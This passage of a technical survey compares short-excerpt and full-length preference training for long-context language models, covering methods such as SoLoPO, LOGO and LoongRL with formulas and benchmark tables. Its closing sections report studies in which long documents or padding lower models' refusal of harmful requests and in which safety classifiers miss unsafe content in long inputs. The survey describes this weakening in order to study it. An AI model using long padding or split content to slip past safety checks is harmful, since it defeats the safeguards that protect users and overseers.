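| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M | 8.56 | 8.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 7.60 | 8.34 |

The test has only 50 questions, so the 14B model's gain of 0.20 could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues did not train a version on long pairs, which might have produced a larger gain.

These models had already trained on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens in both pre-training and fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues tested the 14B model on RULER after each pre-training stage. Its score at 128K was 37.6 after training on 32K sequences, 56.0 after 64K, 83.8 after 128K and 87.6 after 256K. So the models learned to use long inputs by training on long sequences, and the short preference pairs refined that ability.

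According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the reinforcement learning stage of Qwen2.5-Turbo used only short instructions because training on long tasks was expensive and few reward models could score them properly.

### Short, long and mixed pairs compared

*LongReward* (2024) makes the most direct comparison. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B on 10,000 documents of 8K to 64K tokens and 76,000 general examples, then ran DPO on the resulting models with different preference data.

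An existing reward model scored the answers to short prompts. For long prompts, the developers tried the same reward model without the document, which exceeded its context window. They also tried their own method, in which a large model checks each statement in an answer against retrieved passages and rates the answer for helpfulness, logic and completeness. GPT-4o graded the results on 2,350 *LongBench* questions.

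| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 53.8 |
| Short pairs | 54.5 | 56.3 |
| Long pairs, judged without the document | 52.4 | 57.7 |
| Long pairs, judged with passages from the document | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| Short pairs and the better long pairs | 57.3 | 58.7 |

Short pairs produced 80% of the long pairs' gain for Llama but only 42% for GLM. For Llama, they also did better than long pairs with poor labels. Even the better labels contained many errors, since the checking procedure matched human preferences only 66% of the time, against 58% for the reward model that wasn't given the document. A developer who can't judge long answers well may therefore gain as much from short pairs as from long ones. Based on the results for the mixture, the two kinds of data seem to partly complement each other.

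### When short pairs are enough

Whether short-only preference training works appears to depend most on earlier training on long inputs. This came before the short preference stage in Llama 3, Qwen2.5-1M and *LongReward*. Sun and colleagues' Llama model had also been trained on long inputs, and its short-only version scored within 1.3 points of the full-length one on both benchmarks. Their Qwen2.5-7B, which had a pre-training window of 32K and was already weak at 16K, lost the most from short-only DPO.

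The evidence on update steps is less clear. Sun and colleagues improved long-input performance with at most 78 updates, using up to 5,000 examples in batches of 64, while the *LongReward* runs improved it with 400 to 800 updates in batches of 16. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, short-only imitation raised the 7B model's RULER score at 4K from 53.9 to 63.8 but lowered it at 32K from 34.6 to 31.8. Short-only DPO raised the score at both lengths, also within 78 updates. The imitation run used a learning rate ten times as high as the DPO run, so the total change to the weights may matter more than the number of steps. Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been trained on long inputs, gained at both lengths even from short-only imitation.

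How well short training works depends on the task, because some skills have little to do with length. A model that learns to answer fully, follow a format or combine two facts can do so with a short letter or a long report. Answers that show these skills score well on LongBench-Chat, which helps explain the gains in Qwen2.5-1M. But a model gets no practice at finding two paragraphs among hundreds of similar ones if it trains on an excerpt that contains little besides those two.

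### Long distances in a short text

LOGO tries to supply part of that practice without long text. Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs a position number for each token. In most current models, the match between a query and a key depends on the difference between the two tokens' position numbers. According to Yang and colleagues, models do worse beyond their training length mainly because longer inputs contain differences that never occurred in training.

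Tang and colleagues therefore take 8,192 tokens of real text and skip position numbers between its chunks, so that the text appears to span 32K to 80K tokens, depending on the model. Suppose the real text has $k$ tokens in $N$ equal chunks and the target length is $K$. Token $i$, counting from zero, then gets the position

$$p_i = i + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim U\left(1,\; c_i\,\frac{K-k}{N}\right)$$

where $U$ is a uniform random draw and $c_i$ is the number of the token's chunk, counting from one. (The published formula has $i \bmod |C_i|$ in place of $c_i$. That expression gives a token's place within its chunk, but the accompanying text describes it as the chunk index.)

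For example, suppose 12 tokens are split into three chunks of four, with a target length of 48. Each chunk adds (48 − 12)/3 = 12 to the largest possible offset. All tokens in a chunk share one randomly drawn offset, so neighbouring words within the chunk stay next to each other.

| Chunk | Ordinary positions | Possible offsets | Offset drawn | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3 | 1–12 | 5 | 5–8 |
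| 2 | 4–7 | 1–24 | 17 | 21–24 |
| 3 | 8–11 | 1–36 | 30 | 38–41 |

The first and last tokens are now 36 positions apart instead of 11, but the model still processes only 12 tokens. With the largest offset, the last token would get position 47, the final position in a 48-token text.

If the draws are literally independent, the first two chunks could also get offsets of 10 and 2. That would put the second chunk before the first, so an implementation has to keep the offsets in order.

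Shared offsets leave large gaps in each example's position numbers. In one example out of ten, Tang and colleagues draw a separate offset for every token, which covers more of the missing numbers but also puts gaps between the positions of neighbouring words.

### LOGO's loss with two rejected answers

The loss extends SimPO's to two rejected answers, $y_{l1}$ and $y_{l2}$. If $a(x,y)$ is an answer's average log-probability per token, it is

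$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LOGO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\, a(x,y_w) - \frac{\beta}{2}\big[a(x,y_{l1}) + a(x,y_{l2})\big] - \gamma\right) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The last term, with $\lambda = 0.1$, rewards the model for making the chosen answer probable. The published formula has a plus sign before this term, which would have the opposite effect, so the sign must be a mistake.

Tang and colleagues set $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$ for Llama 3. With averages of −0.4 for the chosen answer and −0.9 and −0.7 for the two rejected ones, the margin is 10 × (−0.4 + 0.8) = 4. Subtracting $\gamma$ leaves 1, so the preference part of the loss is $-\log\sigma(1) \approx 0.31$.

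Because the loss averages the rejected answers, a low loss doesn't guarantee that both are less probable than the chosen one. If the rejected answers had averages of −0.3 and −1.3, the loss would also be 0.31, even though the first would be more probable than the chosen answer. Splitting the example into two pairs and averaging their losses would give 2.01, a much stronger signal to correct the error.

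### What LOGO costs and achieves

Each of the 12,000 examples has three answers, so one pass through the data covers about 0.3 billion tokens (12,000 × 3 × 8,192). Tang and colleagues trained for 16 hours on eight A800 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. They also saved memory with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B, a forward pass over 64K real tokens would take about 14 times the compute of one over 8K.

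The next table gives average scores on *LongBench*, excluding its code tasks. For the first two models, LOGO also extended the context window to eight times its original size.

| Model | Before LOGO | After LOGO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 8K window stretched to 64K | 40.7 | 43.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, 4K window stretched to 32K | 27.6 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, 80K window | 43.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, 80K window | 29.0 | 36.1 |
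| Mistral 7B, 32K window | 31.1 | 40.1 |

(The paper prints 42.3 as the starting average of the 80K Llama 3, but its five category scores average 43.1.)

All five models improved. The 80K Llama 3 gained 1.0 to 1.4 points on questions about documents and 4 to 7 points on summaries, synthetic tasks and learning from examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on 12,000 real examples of 32K tokens did not improve this model; two versions averaged 41.8 and 42.8. The 42.8 is doubtful, though, because three of its five category scores are identical to those of the untrained 8K model.

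*LongBench* is a poor test of the spaced positions. Its English inputs average under 7,000 words, not much more than LOGO's real training text, so most questions hardly involve the distances that the spacing simulates. The needle-in-a-haystack test provides better evidence, because the stretched Llama 3 retrieved planted sentences far beyond its original 8K window. The model also predicted text from long books well at lengths up to 64K.

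Tang and colleagues varied three settings on the 80K Llama 3:

- Shortening the real text from 8K to 4K, with the same 64K target, lowered both *LongBench* scores and the quality of next-token prediction. They attribute this to position numbers that came up rarely or never.
- Using more rejected answers, from one to three, improved *LongBench* scores but slightly worsened next-token prediction and took more memory.
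- Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.0 improved next-token prediction a good deal and changed the *LongBench* average by only about 1.5 points.

The experiments did not include training the same model on the same 8K texts with ordinary position numbers. So for models whose windows were already long, the preference loss alone might account for most of the gain.

### Distractors that spacing cannot supply

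A 64K document differs from a spaced-out 8K text in having eight times as many tokens that compete for attention. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the match scores, and they add up to one. Suppose the one relevant token has a score of 8 and $n$ other tokens each have a score of 0. The relevant token's weight is then

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + n}$$

This is 27% when $n$ is 8,192 but only 4% when $n$ is 65,536. Spacing the positions leaves $n$ at 8,192, so the model isn't trained to pick out one token among 65,536.

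A developer can offset some of this dilution without training. Yang and colleagues multiply the match scores by a factor that grows with length, using a formula from the YaRN method. For an eightfold extension the factor is 1.46, which would bring the relevant token's weight at 64K back up to 64%. But the factor also magnifies the scores of misleading passages, so it helps little when a distractor matches the query nearly as well as the right passage does.

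Yang and colleagues also avoid unfamiliar distances when the model is in use, by renumbering positions so that no two are farther apart than positions were in training. With both techniques, Qwen2.5 models trained on at most 32K tokens found a hidden number in texts of up to 1 million tokens more than 80% of the time. Finding one number in unrelated text is an easy task, though, and models trained on longer sequences still extrapolated much better, so familiar distances are only part of what long training provides.

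### Reinforcement learning at moderate lengths

Another way to save compute is to train on shorter texts filled with distractors. *LoongRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute at full length because it samples new answers throughout training. For Qwen2.5-7B, a forward pass over 128K tokens takes about 19 times as much compute as one over 16K.

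Each example starts with a question that requires facts from several passages, and other real documents pad the input to about 16K tokens. The input also contains chains of random 32-character codes, in which each code leads to the next. The question is at the end of one chain, and the other chains end in plausible but wrong questions. The model receives the first code of the correct chain and has to follow it to the question before it can search the documents for the answer.

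For each question, the model writes eight answers, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. An answer earns the reward if its text contains the known answer or is contained in it. This tolerates differences in wording, but "19" would also earn the reward when the known answer is "1960".

The hidden questions were too hard for small models at first, so training began with ordinary padded questions and added the code chains later. The data also included 5,000 short mathematics problems to preserve the models' skills on short inputs. Accuracy on long questions that combine several passages rose by 23.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 21.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. The trained models also handled inputs of up to 128K tokens and passed all the needle-in-a-haystack tests at that length. Wang and colleagues observed that the models had learned to plan, retrieve, reason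 and recheck, a routine that works on inputs of any length.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, tested how well training on 16K data of this kind transfers. They trained three Qwen3 models either on about 15,000 of these hidden-question examples or on their own mixture of 14,000 examples, which covers retrieval, combining evidence and mathematics, with inputs of up to 64K. The seven tests used inputs of up to 130K tokens and included GraphWalks, which requires the model to trace connections through a large network described in the input.

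| Model | Average: untrained | Average: 16K data | Average: mixture up to 64K | GraphWalks: untrained | GraphWalks: 16K data | GraphWalks: mixture up to 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.4 | 58.0 | 60.6 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 52.1 | 53.1 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.8 | 64.6 | 68.2 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 67.8 |

Training on the 16K data produced 43% to 68% of the mixture's average gain. The mixture is longer and more varied, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from length. The 16K data raised *LongBench* question-answering scores by 2 to 4 points on all three models, but three of its five question sets come from the same sources as the training data.

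Training at greater lengths also improves performance on inputs longer than those used in training. *GoLongRL* (2026) trained models of 4 and 30 billion parameters with a 160K context and tested them on finding the right item among near-identical ones. Scores rose by about 12 points on inputs of 128K to 512K, but by only 3.5 and 5.5 points on inputs of 512K to 1 million.

Starting with shorter inputs can even work better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a model on tasks involving several code files, first with 16K-token inputs and then, once the reward stopped rising, with 24K. Starting at 24K led to worse final performance, which the paper attributes to the model's initial difficulty in combining information across long inputs.

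In Xu and colleagues' experiments, however, neither kind of data improved scores much on GraphWalks, where almost any connection in the input may matter. With the 16K data, scores stayed flat or fell slightly on all three models, and the longer mixture added at most 1.8 points.

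## Where an excerpt cannot stand in for the whole text

Training on excerpts assumes that a developer can leave out most of a document without changing the right answer. Some instructions require the whole document. Even when an excerpt would be enough, the developer may choose the wrong one or remove the difficulty that the model needs to practise on.

### Tasks that need most or all of the text

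Translation keeps the whole text (a compression rate of 100%), so the short input is the same as the long one. SoLoPO's consistency term is therefore always zero, which leaves ordinary preference optimization. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method saves nothing here. A program that followed the method literally would even do extra work, because it would process the same text three times per pair instead of twice.

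A summary of a 100-page report can skip repetition, but it needs something from every chapter. Counting causes a different problem. Suppose a 300-page maintenance log mentions 12 equipment failures, and an excerpt collects those entries on two pages. The right count is still 12, but a model that sees only the excerpt just has to count the items in a list. Most of the original task is deciding which of several thousand entries describe a failure, and whoever made the excerpt has already done that.

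An excerpt cannot show that something is absent from the whole text. Confirming that a contract sets no limit on liability, for example, requires the whole contract, because a limit could appear in any part the excerpt leaves out.

There is little direct evidence on how excerpt-trained models handle such tasks. *LongBench v2* includes summarization and learning from many examples, but Sun and colleagues break down the scores only by difficulty and length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B.

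| Training | Under 32K words | 32K–128K words | Over 128K words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| Short-only DPO | 29.7 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| Full-length DPO | 35.9 | 25.6 | 27.6 |
| SoLoPO with DPO | 39.3 | 31.8 | 35.0 |

SoLoPO's lead over full-length DPO is largest on the longest inputs. Those inputs exceed this model's limit of roughly 128,000 tokens, so it can't have processed them whole. The gain must come from better use of part of the text.

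A model can learn from a chunk how to write a fuller and better organised summary, which may raise its score even if it covers no more of the document. LOGO's gain on summaries and LongPO's lead over GPT-4 on them therefore don't necessarily show better coverage. Training on 16K inputs brought no gain on GraphWalks, which may draw on any part of the input.

For tasks that need the whole text, Sun and colleagues suggest compressing the model's internal states instead of the words. Existing techniques discard or merge many of attention's stored keys and values with little loss. The compressed states could then serve as the short input. Sun and colleagues have not tested this. The model would also have to process the whole text to produce the states, so any saving would have to come from later steps.

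### When the excerpt omits a decisive passage

Suppose clause 9 of a 90-page supply contract, on page 12, lets the supplier end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but an amendment on page 72 deletes that clause. The question is whether the supplier can end the agreement early, and the right answer is no.

A search for text that resembles the question will find clause 9 but could miss the amendment. The amendment may consist of the words "Delete clause 9", which share almost nothing with the question. Given only the clause, a model will answer "Yes, with 30 days' notice". A judge that sees the same excerpt will mark this as correct, so the preference pair will have "Yes" as the chosen answer and "No" as the rejected one.

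The table shows SoLoPO's loss for two policies that behave identically on the excerpt, where "Yes" has an average log-probability of −0.2 per token and "No" has −1.2. The loss uses SimPO rewards with $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1.4$ and $\alpha = 1$.

| Policy | Log-probability of "Yes" on the whole contract | Preference part | Consistency term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the amendment | −0.2 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
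| Takes the amendment into account | −1.5 | 0.44 | 2.60 | 3.04 |

The policy that handles the contract correctly has seven times the loss, so training on this pair teaches a policy to ignore the amendment.

Other methods that connect the excerpt to the full text have the same weakness. Ordinary DPO on the whole contract with these two answers trains the policy to prefer "Yes". LongPO takes its rejected answer from the whole document, so if the model uses the amendment and correctly answers "No", that becomes the rejected answer. Zhang and colleagues also assume in OPSDL that the extract contains the core information. A teacher given only clause 9 assigns "No" a low probability, so training makes that answer less likely. Short-only training does the least harm, because "Yes" is the right answer to the excerpt and the loss does not depend on the rest of the contract.

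Sun and colleagues' experiments largely avoid this error because their questions have known answers and their padding is unrelated text. If a lawyer who had read the whole contract supplied the answer "No", all 32 samples from the excerpt would probably be wrong, and the pipeline would discard the question. *SPELL* keeps a question only if a strong model gives the same answer at both lengths, so it would also discard this one if the model noticed the amendment. But discarding such questions means the policy gets no training on amendments.

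Models often fail to point out conflicting facts in a text. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested this by placing two conflicting facts in texts of about 1,000 and 25,000 words. In the shorter texts, models almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for a name only, which discouraged comment. Without that instruction, models reported more conflicts but still missed a large majority.

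*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) found that models had more trouble with contradictions inside a single document than with those between documents. Most models did as well or slightly better when the conflicting documents were far apart, so distance was not the problem. The tests included Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, so current models may do better.

A contract can also contradict itself without any formal amendment. In one example from *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark for legal reasoning, one section defines a shareholder as anyone holding at least 5% of the equity, while another defines it as anyone with voting rights. An excerpt containing only one of these definitions would look complete.

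### Choosing better excerpts and adding full-length pairs

Better evidence selection is one remedy. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which a model lists a clause's references to other clauses, such as "subject to Clause 10". This would help with many contracts, but in the example the amendment refers to clause 9, while clause 9 contains no reference to the amendment. A selection program would also have to search the rest of the contract for references to each clause it had picked.

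LongMab's search over chunks is a tested way to select them better, but it needs the correct answer in advance. Duan and colleagues also note that the search needs to be more efficient for extremely long texts.

Another remedy is to mix in full-length pairs whose answers depend on distant passages. A developer who wrote the amendments and inserted them into real contracts would know the right answers in advance. If one DPO update in ten used a full 128K contract and the rest used 1K excerpts, training Qwen2.5-7B would take about 37 times as much compute as using excerpts alone, but only about a tenth as much as full-length training.

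The evidence for mixing lengths comes from ordinary tasks. In *LongReward*, a mixture of short and long pairs beat long pairs alone for one of two models. *Instella* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes mixing lengths before preference optimization. The developers fine-tuned on short and long instructions in a ratio of 4 to 6, then ran DPO on inputs of at most 2K tokens, and performance on long tasks still improved. Neither experiment tested passages that override one another.

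### Random and related distractors

A model can easily ignore a paragraph about a football club when the question is about a university. Real documents contain harder distractors, such as last year's figures or a similar clause for another product. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their randomly padded training data lack realism. Their RULER tests use the same kind of padding, so the scores don't measure how well the trained models handle related text.

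Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Lost in the Noise* on several benchmarks, including MuSiQue, the source of SoLoPO's training questions. They added either a random document or a misleading text written by a language model to resemble the question. They filtered out distractors that helped with the answer. The table gives MuSiQue scores.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Misleading text |
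|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |

A few passages that are on topic but lack the answer can cause most of the loss in accuracy. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled inputs of up to 128K tokens with short passages and varied the share of this kind. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% of these passages caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

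They explain this with the way attention divides its weight. Suppose the right passage has a match score of 9, related distractors have 8 and unrelated ones have 1. With 100 distractors, $h$ of them related, the right passage's share of attention is

$$\frac{e^9}{e^9 + h\,e^8 + (100-h)\,e}$$

This share is 97% with no related distractors, 21% with 10, 5% with 50 and 3% with 100. The same arithmetic explains why removing some of the related passages helps little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by shortening the input, unless it removed nearly all the related passages.

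Natural documents may be less misleading than these results suggest. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, asked 270 questions about real documents and added either related or random documents of similar length. gpt-5-mini scored 3.0 points lower with two related documents than with two random ones, and 4.1 points lower with four. Results for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 were mixed. These models are newer than most of those in Lee and colleagues' tests, and the added documents were not written to mislead them.

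Gao and colleagues' curve suggests that replacing a tenth of the random padding in SoLoPO's training data with related passages might supply much of the missing difficulty without making the input longer. Sun and colleagues did not test this change. It would also raise the risk of extraction error, because the passages most similar to the question are the ones most likely to affect the answer. An outdated draft and a valid amendment can look almost alike, but the policy model should ignore the draft and follow the amendment. Gao's and Luo's teams both used language models to remove distractors that contained the answer. A training pipeline would also have to check for passages that change the answer.

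Lee and colleagues had mixed results when they trained Qwen3-4B on inputs with misleading distractors. The model's average over 11 tests fell from 24.6 to 16.7 with supervised fine-tuning but rose to 31.5 with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Adding a reward for identifying helpful information raised the average further, to 33.4, but lowered the MuSiQue score from 22.4 to 20.5. Lee and colleagues did not test preference pairs.

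### Long answers

Shortening the input does not shorten the answer. For a document of $N$ tokens and answers of $c$ tokens each, the linear formula for SoLoPO's speedup becomes

$$\frac{2(N+c)}{(1+2\rho)N + 3c}$$

For an 8,000-token document and a 1,000-token excerpt, the speedup falls as the answers get longer:

| Answer length | Speedup |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 1.55 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1.25 |
| 6,000 tokens | 1.00 |
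| 8,000 tokens | 0.94 |

When answers exceed 6,000 tokens, SoLoPO takes more compute than ordinary training because it processes three answers instead of two. Sampling also takes a lot of compute at that length, because 32 answers of 6,000 tokens each add up to 192,000 generated tokens per question, however short the excerpt is.

The training signal also gets weaker. Suppose only 60 tokens in a 6,000-token report depend on finding the right passage, and the log-probability of each is 1.0 lower on the long input. SimPO averages over all the tokens, so the difference is only 0.01 per token and has little effect on the consistency term.

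Sun and colleagues designed SoLoPO for long inputs and left long outputs to future work. They suggest treating a long output and a short one as equivalent if both achieve the same thing, such as two chains of reasoning that reach the same answer or two versions of a story with the same plot. This seems sensible for reasoning, where the final answer can be checked. It fits a detailed audit report less well, because a shorter version would leave out findings that the reader needs.

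### Safe behaviour learned on short prompts

Developers also use preference training, mostly with short prompts, to make models refuse harmful requests. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether this behaviour holds when a request comes with a long document. Their benchmark has 1,543 cases, with documents averaging 5,424 words. All 16 models they tested gave safe responses less often with the document than with the request alone.

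The two scores are not directly comparable because, with the document, a case counts as safe only if the model responds safely both when the instruction comes before the text and when it comes after. The third column below shows the expected score if the document had no effect and the two responses were independent. The two responses are probably related, which would make the expected score higher.

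| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe, with document | Expected from stricter scoring alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

Stricter scoring could explain most of the fall for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not the collapse of the two small open models, which are the same ones Sun and colleagues trained. All the models in the study are now old.

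Length accounts for only part of the drop in safety. Related documents lowered safety more than unrelated documents or random words of the same length. For GPT-4o, most of the drop came with the first 500 words of related text, while the Llama 3.1 models kept becoming less safe as the text grew.

The closest training comparison is in another paper called *LongSafety*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned two versions of each of two models, one on safety examples averaging 40.9K tokens and the other on the same questions and responses without the documents. Both training sets also included general long-input examples. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on a multiple-choice test with 32K-token inputs.

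| Safety data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF, an existing short dataset | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails, an existing short dataset | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| Matched questions, without documents | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Matched questions, with documents | 54.5 | 63.7 |

The matched short data produced just over 60% of the long data's gain. The existing short datasets produced much smaller gains, so the choice of questions mattered at least as much as length. Several of the test's tasks appear in the training data, which favours both matched versions.

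Removing the documents also discards more than replacing them with excerpts would. In some tasks, the harmful material is in the document, so without the document the example lacks what the response is about. An excerpt containing that material might do better, but the study did not test one. The study also used supervised fine-tuning, so the result may differ for preference pairs, and its data consist mainly of long inputs with short outputs.

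Longer inputs can make some models refuse more and others refuse less. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave AI agents harmful and harmless tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to roughly 10% according to the abstract, but only to about half its original level according to the results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high.

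Ordinary instruction-following also got worse, as scores on the harmless tasks show. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's dropped to zero. The decline was slower when the padding came before the task, which kept the instructions close to the point where the agent had to act. When a model refuses a request in a long input, the refusal may therefore be due to confusion as much as caution.

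Separate safety classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, have a similar weakness. Developers train them almost entirely on short text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 of these classifiers. As inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe content they caught fell by more than 50% on average. The cause was the shrinking proportion of unsafe text rather than the length itself.

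Splitting the input into chunks and checking each one, with settings chosen by input length, improved the average result of six classifiers by 22% without retraining. The chunks are similar in length to the texts the classifiers were trained on, but they have the same limit as excerpts, because a classifier that checks one chunk at a time can miss content that is harmful only in combination with another part of the document.
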